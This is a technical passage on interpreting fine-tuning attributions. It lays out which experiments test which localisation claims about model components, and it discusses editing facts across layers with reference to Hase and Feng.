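A high first-order score supports a narrow claim: if all other weights stay at their base values, this component's weight change will probably raise the metric on these inputs. Broader claims need different experiments:

| Claim | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| The component's weight change can produce part of the behaviour | Patch its fine-tuned weights into the base model |
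| The behaviour depends on that weight change | Restore its old weights in the fine-tuned model |
| The change contains the fact and not just the form of the task | Compare it with an update trained on the form alone |
| The behaviour doesn't use the component at all | Replace its output with a constant in the fine-tuned model |
| This is the best place to train or edit | Train or edit there, and compare with other places of equal size |

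The highest score is not enough to show that a skill is located in a component. The skill may also depend on components that did not change, and another component may hold a second copy of what the first one learned. Even if a component passes the first three tests, the fact might be stored there only because of the details of one training run. Training on the same data with different layers frozen could have stored it elsewhere.

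A component with a low score can still matter to the behaviour, because it may carry out an essential step with weights it had before fine-tuning. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour might do better to target that component than the one that stores the change, although disabling it would probably damage older abilities too.

Places other than the highest-scoring component may also be worth editing. Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that an editor can change a fact at many points in a model, regardless of where localisation places it. Feng and colleagues agree that many layers can hold a fact, but their freezing experiments show that the choice of layer affects which inferences the model can draw from it. They recommend editing a fact throughout the model, so that the model can use it in both the first and second steps of an inference.
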